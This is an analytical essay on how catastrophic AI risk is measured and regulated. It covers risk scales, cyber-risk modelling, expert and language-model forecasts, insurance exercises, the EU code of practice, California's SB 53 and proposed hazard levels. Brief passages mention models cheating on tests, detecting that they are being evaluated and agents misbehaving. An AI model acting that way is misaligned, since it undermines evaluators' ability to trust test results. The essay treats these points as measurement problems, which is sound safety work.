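The scale has an inconsistency that would matter if regulators adopted it. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million of damage, but level 4 equates it with $1 million. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would therefore rank with 40,000 deaths instead of 5,000. This looks like a mistake, because an example of level 4 harm elsewhere in the paper involves losses of $500 billion.

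The report card uses the highest level of any scenario, which also hides how many dangers there are. If ten unrelated scenarios each have a 4% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about one in three. Rated as a single risk, they would reach level 7, but the card would show level 6. When team members disagree, they compare their assumptions and then keep the highest remaining estimate. This guards against complacency, but a large team will tend to report a higher risk than a small one for the same system.

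Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different assessors may get different results. But each assessment carries a code for its depth and for whether one person or a team did it, so readers can tell a quick scan from a thorough study.

### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded companies' safety frameworks, has tried to estimate harm in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine types of cyberattack, each a combination of attacker, target and method. SaferAI's researchers first used threat reports and past cases to estimate the yearly damage from each type with little or no use of AI. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

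The researchers' next and hardest step was to turn scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, into changes in the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. No data show, for example, how many more ransomware gangs there would be if a model solved a certain Cybench task. The researchers therefore asked experts for a best estimate and a range for each quantity.

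For one of the nine types, nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others. The researchers also had language models act as experts, which let them cover all nine types. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

Finally, the researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each input from the range the experts gave, calculated the damage, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

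The same method would narrow the range in the invented example, because four independent errors are unlikely all to point the same way. Suppose that each input has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the best guess, and that its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The total then has a 95% chance of being within a factor of:

3^√4 = 9

This gives a range of about 44 to 3,600 deaths a year instead of 5 to 32,400. The simulated totals would average about 750, well above the middle value of 400, because a few very high totals raise the average. Two analysts with the same inputs could therefore report either figure. If the errors are related, perhaps because the same pessimistic expert supplied all four inputs, the range widens again.

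The AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios. The estimates rose considerably further for a model able to solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. AI helped attackers most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts usually predicted smaller increases than the human experts and gave narrower ranges. The results for the eight types that human experts did not estimate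 may therefore be too low, and their ranges too narrow.

The method also gives the same estimate to every model that saturates the benchmarks. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used only Cybench and estimated only the chance that an attacker creates working malware. It found that the models of the time helped the attacker slightly.

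Other methods link tests to harm. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others that measures how much AI lowers the cost of the most expensive steps in a cyberattack. Costs are easier to measure than the number of future attackers, but they don't give a probability of disaster. For biology, Righetti starts from a hypothetical trial result, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. If other researchers agreed in advance on how to get from the trial result to the change in risk, a real trial would produce a risk estimate as soon as it ended.

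### Estimates and guarantees in other industries

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published in December 2025, compares AI with nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the danger seems. One such requirement might be that no single fault can cause a death. The paper recommends the same combination for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing deployment.

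The deterministic half is harder for AI. A developer can guarantee that a computer has no network connection, but it cannot guarantee that a model will never help with a weapon, because nobody can work out how a model will behave from its billions of internal numbers. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, AI regulators would have to rely more on probability estimates than aviation regulators do, with much worse data.

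The paper leaves the acceptable level of risk to policymakers. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator sets that level, whereas AI companies mostly set their own thresholds. SaferAI researchers led both this paper and the cyber study, so the recommendation is not independent support for SaferAI's method.

### Two panels of experts

Researchers can ask experts for the final number instead of building up an estimate from its parts. Two such exercises, both published in 2026, gave very different answers.

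In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) that its expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

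| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute: language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2025 | May to June 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Forecasters | 272 AI experts | Members of a standing panel on AI | GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Death of at least 10% of humanity | Death of at least 10% of humanity |
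| Assumption | No new AI-specific safety measures | None stated | None for the main forecast |
| Combined result | Average | Not stated | Middle value |
| By 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | Not asked | 2% | 6% |

The definitions probably explain much of the gap. Ten per cent of humanity is about 820 million people, roughly 820 times the first survey's threshold of 1 million deaths. If, for illustration, an event with 100 times as many deaths were a tenth as likely, raising the threshold that much would reduce a 21.5% chance to about 0.75%, which is much closer to 0.3%.

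An event could also count as catastrophic in the first survey without killing anyone. A cyberattack as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion, would qualify, and so would the collapse of democracy worldwide. The survey's thresholds equate one death with $100,000, which is 1/200 of the value implied by California's legal definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the qualifying outcomes may not be equally bad and that experts may have had different ones in mind.

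Estimates also depend on which safety measures experts assume. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume practical new measures, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, although all stayed above 5%. Members of the institute's panel could allow for whatever measures they expected.

Another possible cause is the way the first survey collected answers. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no opinion who divided it evenly would assign 20% to catastrophe. A few extreme answers can also raise an average. If nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10% but the median is 1%.

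The 24 risks overlap. One of them, competition between developers, is more a cause of harm than a kind of harm, and an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 unrelated risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The experts may not have meant to imply a total near that, so the survey is more useful for ranking the risks than for estimating their combined probability.

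The two panels may also differ in who took part. Many of Saeri and colleagues' respondents are co-authors of the study, and people who volunteer for a long survey about AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do. We can't tell from the published figures how much of the difference in results comes from the respondents and how much from the questions. To find out, researchers would have to ask both panels for the chance of at least 1,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths from AI by the same date, and report the answers the same way.

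### Forecasts by language models

The institute's automated forecasts come from an ensemble of leading language models, and a public dashboard tracks them over time. Models can be queried repeatedly, so they can give probabilities for many dates and sizes of harm and update them as events unfold. The dashboard also covers smaller disasters caused by cyberattacks, epidemics or misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

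The institute argues that these forecasts can be trusted because a model matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. That result is good evidence of skill on questions whose answers are now known, but weaker evidence of skill on very rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 0.5% chance, about five should happen, so telling 0.5% from 0.1% takes a great many questions.

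The main forecast is almost impossible to check directly. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, a forecaster who said 0.47% will look barely more accurate than one who said 5%, because both expected that outcome. The first expert survey is easier to test because, if its estimates are right, it would be surprising if none of its 18 risks led to losses of $100 billion by then.

Some of the institute's other forecasts can be checked much sooner. In September the models predicted that the best AI system would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, on 10 March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the high end of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. If the score is that high, the dashboard's risk figure should also rise, unless other news has lowered it. This would test whether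 the forecasts are consistent but wouldn't show that they are accurate.

The models also estimate a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe in the next 12 months. For the total risk to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the average yearly risk after those 12 months has to be more than ten times as high. Over the next year or two, forecasts about smaller incidents could show whether harm is growing nearly that fast.

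Agreement between the models would not be strong evidence either, because they were trained on much the same text, which probably includes earlier expert forecasts. Even so, their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Is a poor estimate better than none?

Many risk specialists distrust figures like these. Ziosi and colleagues, in their Oxford-led review of open problems, warn that a score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare fields or divide up a budget. A minister who reads "400 deaths a year" may never see the range from 5 to 32,400. Once the figure is in an official document, people may also stop looking for scenarios it leaves out.

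Some harms are particularly hard to express as a probability and a loss. Loss of control has no historical record for estimating its frequency, and a violation of human rights has no obvious price. Adding up different risks also raises the question of whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, which Ziosi and colleagues consider unresolved. In some industries, engineers may accept a new danger if they reduce another by at least as much. Applied to AI, that rule could let a company offset weaker protection against bioweapons with better protection against cyberattacks.

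The reply is that people already make these estimates without writing them down. A company that releases a model has decided the risk is low enough, and a regulator that allows the release has accepted that decision. When Anthropic calls a risk "low", the word could mean one in 50 or one in a million. If the company published the inputs to its estimate, critics could object to a particular one, such as the number of attackers. SaferAI gives this as a main reason for publishing figures it does not consider ready for use.

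This reply makes a convincing case for publishing the calculation, but a much weaker one for a single headline number. The EU's code of practice accepts a risk score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or in figures. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to present any of these so that readers can see the uncertainty and the different ways a harm could occur. A range published with its inputs would show both better than a score. A curve would be better still for extreme risks, because it could show the chance of at least 100 deaths, at least 10,000, and so on.

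A risk estimate covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts cannot give a probability to a catastrophe nobody has imagined, so their estimate of the total risk will tend to be too low. The paper proposes continually identifying more of these catastrophes by having one team write detailed disaster scenarios. Insurance underwriters would then independently estimate the probability and loss for each scenario.

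The underwriters would treat the total loss over a period as a sum:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the uncertain number of disasters, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the expected total loss is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. The invented example multiplied frequency by severity in the same way, but the underwriters also keep the whole distribution of possible totals, so very large losses remain visible.

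### What insurers could add

The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers had never suffered catastrophic losses from terrorism, and they neither charged for the risk nor excluded it from their policies. Congress then created a programme that shares extreme losses between insurers and the government. Each year, as part of this programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI.

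The scenarios are very specific. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to recover. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, and the government's share of the total. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion.

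All but the smallest insurers in this market must take part, and at least 90% of them respond. The programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. An AI version could work in much the same way, because insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a long power cut or an epidemic, whether or not AI caused it. Insurers would also all estimate the cost of the same scenario, which is rarely possible with AI companies' own risk assessments.

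However, the Treasury asks only what an attack would cost, which is probably easier to estimate than how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities too. They would have no more past AI disasters to learn from than anyone else, but they estimate unusual losses for a living and lose money when they are wrong.

A global AI disaster might also be too large and too interconnected for this approach. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest starting with experiments. Even ordinary cyber risk may not fit the existing programme. FDD (2026), a think tank, told the Treasury in May that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and that private reinsurers could not fill the gap. It wants a separate federal programme for cyber losses. This criticism applies more to how the existing programme shares losses than to its yearly questionnaire,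 which the government could copy without promising to pay for any losses.

If insurers sold cover for AI disasters, the price would be an imperfect measure of risk, because it would include the insurer's costs and profit as well as the expected loss, and would reflect only what the policy covers. With a limit of $1 billion, an insurer would pay the same for a $1 billion disaster as for a $100 billion one, so the price would not reflect the extra $99 billion of losses. These limitations would apply whether or not insurers' prices encouraged AI companies to be safer. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability insurers' prices will do so, while a blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that they will.

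## What have governments and standards bodies agreed to measure?

Governments have agreed on how a tester should plan, run and report a test of an AI model, but not on a risk scale that would turn the results into a level of danger with consequences attached. The US Treasury goes further with insurers by sending them all the same scenario and questions, which makes their answers comparable. Official work on AI testing is at roughly the stage where two laboratories can count the bacteria in a glass of water in the same way, but no law states how many make the water unsafe.

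### Agreement on procedure

The main US document on procedure is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released it for public comment in early 2026. It covers automated benchmark tests, in which a program or another model marks the answers. It is voluntary and sets no score at which a model counts as dangerous.

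The draft strongly influenced the ten-member international network of government testing bodies. Members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and published their points of agreement in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes these points as a preliminary consensus that reflects much of CAISI's work.

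UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the practices the members agreed on, which few people would dispute. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report each test separately, include uncertainty estimates, and consider different languages and cultures.

Members and industry had not settled whether a test should be based on a risk model, a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, nobody can tell how much danger a score indicates. They also had not agreed on how to test whole systems, what to keep secret, or how flexible a template for test reports should be.

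In July 2026 the network used the guide described earlier to turn part of this consensus into detailed instructions for outside testers. The guide takes three aims from the NIST draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be manageable. These aims often conflict. For example, a realistic month-long task may cost too much to repeat.

Some of the instructions are particularly useful for extreme risks. Testers should record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, keep full logs, and search them for signs of cheating. They should report any output that mentions being tested, though the absence of such output does not prove that the model hasn't detected the test. They should also choose a statistic that suits the purpose, such as an average for typical performance or a worst case for risk. If a model fails nine questions about dangerous pathogens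 but answers a tenth perfectly every time, its average score is only 10%, even though it reliably gives an answer that an attacker might need.

The guide is much narrower than its subject. It leaves out:

- tests of safeguards, including attempts to jailbreak a model
- tests of agents
- tests of propensity
- uplift studies
- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- tests on open-ended tasks in the real world
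- the design of new tests
- the interpretation of results

The guide therefore covers only part of a model's capabilities and none of the other steps between a model and a harm. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help a tester decide whether a score of 60% is alarming.

The network had a practical reason to start with automated tests, since a new testing organisation will probably run them first. The guide refers readers to other publications for agents and uplift studies, which the network may cover later. But it warns that automation tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can mark. An official standard that begins with automated tests could lead a whole field to do the same.

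### Developers write their own tiers under the EU code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. Developers can choose to follow the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

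Under the code, developers divide each main risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's present level. Each developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for mistakes in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

These rules don't require developers to use the same tiers, and the word "measurable" doesn't specify a unit. One developer could define its second tier by how much a model helps a novice, another by how much it helps a trained biologist, and both could comply. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, sets its own tiers for the EU's four risk domains, as the code permits.

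The tiers are easier to check because developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. If a company predicts that this will take two years and it takes six months, the regulator has evidence of how well the company forecasts, even though it cannot compare the tier with a competitor's.

The rules on testing are closer to a common standard. According to the network's guide, the code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is correct for the conditions of the test, without errors in the method. In the governments' third joint exercise, some attempts failed because a prompt gave the wrong file name, which is a problem of internal validity. A test can meet all three requirements and still use tasks that no other developer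 uses.

Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The code requires it to include all relevant test results, the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and any human baselines. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This would clear up the confusion between Meta's risk ratings, which account for safeguards, and OpenAI's, which do not. But the developer need not publish the report in full.

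The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If 40% of the attempts contain a fault, five samples have a 92% chance of including at least one faulty attempt. If 10% do, the chance is 41%, and a reader would need 29 samples to raise it to 95%.

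### When is a model "similarly safe or safer"?

The code also contains an official method for comparing two models. A developer that shows a new model to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, has lighter duties for that risk. The comparison works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a reference model. It must either have gone on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable.
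2. The developer checks whether the new model makes any materially different harmful scenario plausible.
3. It runs relevant, inexpensive benchmarks on both models. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any of them, apart from a negligible margin.
4. It looks for other differences that could raise the risk, such as new tools, weaker safeguards or a greater tendency to misbehave.
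5. It allows a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.
6. It justifies all this in the Model Report.

If the new model passes, the developer does not have to arrange outside tests of that risk before release. After release, the code also exempts the developer from giving independent evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Passing for cyberattacks does not exempt the developer from arranging outside tests for biological weapons.

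The third step needs more evidence than it may seem to. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly and the new model answers 58% of another 100 from the same pool. The new model appears slightly weaker, but the 95% margin of error is almost 14 percentage points, so it could be 11 or 12 points stronger. To show with the same confidence that it is at most two points stronger, the developer would need about 1,160 questions per model, though usually fewer if both models answered the same questions. The rule should reward precise results rather than just the lack of a significant difference, because a small test can easily miss a real one.

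Saturated tests create a similar problem. If both models score 98% on a biology quiz, they will appear equally capable even if one is far better at planning an experiment. The new model would also look safer if testers put less effort into eliciting its capabilities than they did for the other model.

If each model that passed became the reference for the next, small tolerances could also add up, as small marginal risks can. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this.

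Despite these weaknesses, the comparison is the closest thing to a shared measuring procedure in official texts. It requires measuring only whether a new model is more dangerous than a reference model, which leaves out the hardest question, how dangerous the reference model is in absolute terms. At present each developer chooses its own reference, so one company's "similarly safe" model may be much more dangerous than another's. If the AI Office named one reference model and one set of tests for each risk, all developers would at least be measuring against the same baseline.

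Under a second, much cruder comparison in the code, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense if the stolen model would add nothing to what the downloadable one offers. But a model can be worse than a downloadable one at most things and better at virology, so "inferior" needs a definition that covers such cases.

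### Where European enforcement stands

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also demand information and test models itself, so it could require two developers to explain why they placed similar models in different tiers.

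Formal standards are further behind. The AI Act lets developers rely on the code until a harmonised European standard covers the same duties. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write such standards, have concentrated on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than tests of general-purpose models for extreme risks. The code is the closest thing to a standard, but signing it is optional, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Developers that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

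### What California makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and relies more heavily on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it takes account of national and international standards. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

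The state receives some information that the public does not. Developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but must explain the removals as far as they can.

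SB 53 defines how large a catastrophe must be but leaves each developer to decide which test results would indicate a risk of one. A company could set and publish a high threshold and still comply. Companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks or making false statements about risk, so California needs a way to check what they write.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain behind the law. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then verify their claims. The report presents this as a response to a dilemma about timing. Regulating too early may produce bad rules that are hard to remove, but waiting too long leaves people exposed.

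Singer and colleagues argue that verification depends on choices California is making now. The state has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports so that serious ones get attention. They also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

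For measurement, the most important feature of a framework is its level of detail. If a company writes "we test for biological risk before release", an inspector can check the statement by asking whether a test took place. If it writes "we add safeguards if novices with the model complete at least twice as many laboratory steps as novices with the internet alone", the inspector needs the data and can find that the company was wrong. If California requires the second kind of statement, it will gain evidence for a common threshold without having to set one now. New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, so its choices could spread.

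### A common format for test results

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 gives the public the same facts about every test in a standard format. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) to try to fill this gap. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote a three-page template that developers can fill in. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks.

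| Subject in STREAM | What a reader needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which harmful scenario the test concerns, and what result would cause concern |
| Construction and scoring | What the questions are like, and who or what marks the answers |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, effort and safeguards |
| Model performance | The score, its uncertainty and the number of attempts |
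| Baseline | How people or other models do on the same test |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and how the result affected its decision |

Meta's comparison of its model with rivals on the Virology Capabilities Test shows why this would help. To decide whether the model's lead of about two points over GPT-5.4 means anything, a reader needs the margins of error and confirmation that both models had the same tools, number of attempts and safeguards. To decide whether the score indicates a dangerous capability, the reader needs the score of human experts and the score at which Meta would have acted. A report that followed STREAM would give this kind of information in one place.

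A complete report can still describe a poor test, or one that can't be compared with the test in another complete report. STREAM would show how the tests differ. This achieves much less than removing the differences, but it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous a model is. It would also take developers little extra work, since they already have most of the information.

The main difficulty is that some details need to stay secret. A detailed account of which laboratory steps a model can explain might help someone who wants to cause harm, and published test questions may end up in the next model's training data. Developers could give regulators the full report and publish a version without the sensitive items, as long as both used the same headings.

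### Hazard levels for models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from late 2026, would go much further and create an official risk scale. The Washington Sun, a news site, hosts the text, which names no author or issuing office. It reads like a summary from a congressional office, but nothing in it confirms that, so its only authority comes from its arguments.

According to the framework, AI has "no common measuring stick". Under its proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities,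 and test whether the safeguards matched the hazard.

The proposal does not state how many levels there would be or what would move a model from one to the next. It cites two precedents that work very differently from each other, the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The Department of Energy places its nuclear facilities in three main categories. For most facilities, assessors start by comparing the quantity of each radioactive material with a threshold. Under the department's 1992 standard, since revised, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in Category 3, the lowest, and 900 grams put it in Category 2. Engineers derived such thresholds from the radiation dose that a release could give someone nearby. If a facility holds several materials, assessors divide each quantity by its threshold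 and add the fractions. A facility with half the threshold quantity of one material and 60% of another has a total of 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1.

Experts assign biosafety levels by judgement rather than by calculation. They consider how a pathogen spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a vaccine or treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do, then choose one of four sets of precautions. These range from basic good practice at level 1 to sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply at level 4.

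| | Nuclear hazard categories | Biosafety levels | Proposed AI hazard levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What assessors examine | A facility and the material in it | A pathogen and the planned work | A model |
| Main evidence | Quantity of material compared with a threshold | Expert judgement about known traits | Not stated, apart from checks against real incidents |
| What a level describes | The harm a release could cause | The precautions a laboratory needs | The hazard, with matching safeguards |
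| Several hazards at once | Assessors add the fractions | The most dangerous one usually decides | Not stated |

### What would replace the grams of plutonium?

The amount of computing used to train a model is the closest equivalent to a quantity of material. It has a true zero, engineers can estimate it before training ends, and an inspector could check it against records. Lawmakers already use it to decide which models to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶.

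But training compute measures what went into a model, and is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can make a model less dangerous in biology while using a similar amount of compute, and a larger token limit can make a model much more capable with no further training. Better training methods also let each generation reach a given ability with less compute. Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine first, but not to decide what level those models belong to.

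Test scores measure the danger more directly, but they are much less like a measurement in grams. Two competent inspectors who weigh the same plutonium will get the same answer, but two who test the same AI model may not, and the model, unlike plutonium, may behave differently because it is being measured. Regulators also can't add the results for different dangers. A model at half the threshold for biology and 60% of the threshold for cyberattacks has not crossed any threshold, unless the same attacker can combine the two abilities.

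Uplift is probably the best candidate in principle, because it measures a model's effect on the world, much as a radiation dose measures a release's effect on a person. For known biological weapons, a level could begin where novices with the model are at least twice as likely to complete a defined set of laboratory steps. But the largest trial so far was too small to show whether mid-2025 models reached that threshold, and nobody has yet shown that cheaper tests can predict uplift.

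Part of the hazard from loss of control can be measured. A company can record how many agents it runs, how much computing power they have and which systems they can change. A thousand agents with access to the code that trains the next model are a greater hazard than ten with access to a calendar, even if all use the same model. Examiners inside a company could verify these figures, but could not tell from them whether the agents are inclined to misbehave.

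Nuclear assessors rate a hazard by what could happen if the active safeguards failed, and then decide which safeguards it needs. The hazard level of an AI model should likewise describe its capability without removable safeguards. If assessors rated models with their filters on, a dangerous model with good filters would get a low level, which might then excuse the company from maintaining those filters.

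Biosafety levels are the more realistic comparison. They show that a government can run a useful scale based on expert judgement, without a single measured quantity. But pathogens change slowly, and decades of laboratory infections have taught experts which precautions work, whereas a new AI model may arrive every few weeks, with few real incidents to learn from. Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI Safety Levels, but no longer uses those levels to rate models.

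Six months is also very little time. The international network took about seven months after its San Diego meeting to produce guidance on automated tests alone, and it didn't assign a danger level to any result. The agencies could publish provisional levels in six months, perhaps with a dated list of example models at each level. Examples would help because two assessors who disagree about what "significant" means may still agree that a new model resembles one on the list.

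### A scale that the public cannot see

The US government may already have its own working scale. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on an OECD website, CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to test leading models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes the order's assessment of cyber capabilities as classified.

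The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was final. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start to use them. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

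There are good reasons to hide the questions in a cyberattack test, but weaker ones to hide the scale. Schools keep exam papers secret until the day but publish the grades and what they mean. With a secret scale, the government can compare the five companies' models, but a hospital, an insurer or a foreign regulator cannot use the result. One of the federation's fellows is working on independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, which would be a partial remedy.

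### Who should define the scale?

Those who want government to write the standards argue that a company should not decide how dangerous its own product is. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a blueprint for federal standards that would apply to each developer's safety framework (ARI, 2026). Government examiners would check that developers met the standards. The government would draw on industry practice, its own analysis and independent experts to write them, and would revise them periodically. Accredited private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies they check.

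In September, ARI and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute made a similar demand in a letter to Senate leaders, saying that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. FAR.AI also signed the letter. It publishes its own safeguard standard, so it would have an interest in which standard the government chose.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) accepts much of this. It calls for mandatory government tests before the most advanced models are released, and wants governments to set the safety standards. But it says governments should involve industry from the start and build on its existing practices, while keeping the final decisions. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on test specifications and testers' qualifications, so that one country can accept another's results when the methods are equivalent.

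Microsoft develops models and rents out computing power, so it has a reason to prefer standards that resemble current practice. It may also be right that nobody else has enough experience to write workable ones. Its proposal should be judged by whether officials could choose a measure that the companies disliked. To do that, officials would need their own testers, computers and classified information about weapons, which the paper says governments should invest in.

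The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would give private bodies a larger role. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines catastrophe using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's definition. The government would license independent verification organisations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Each very large developer would have to retain one to judge continually whether its framework and safeguards achieve an "acceptable" level of risk reduction. Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

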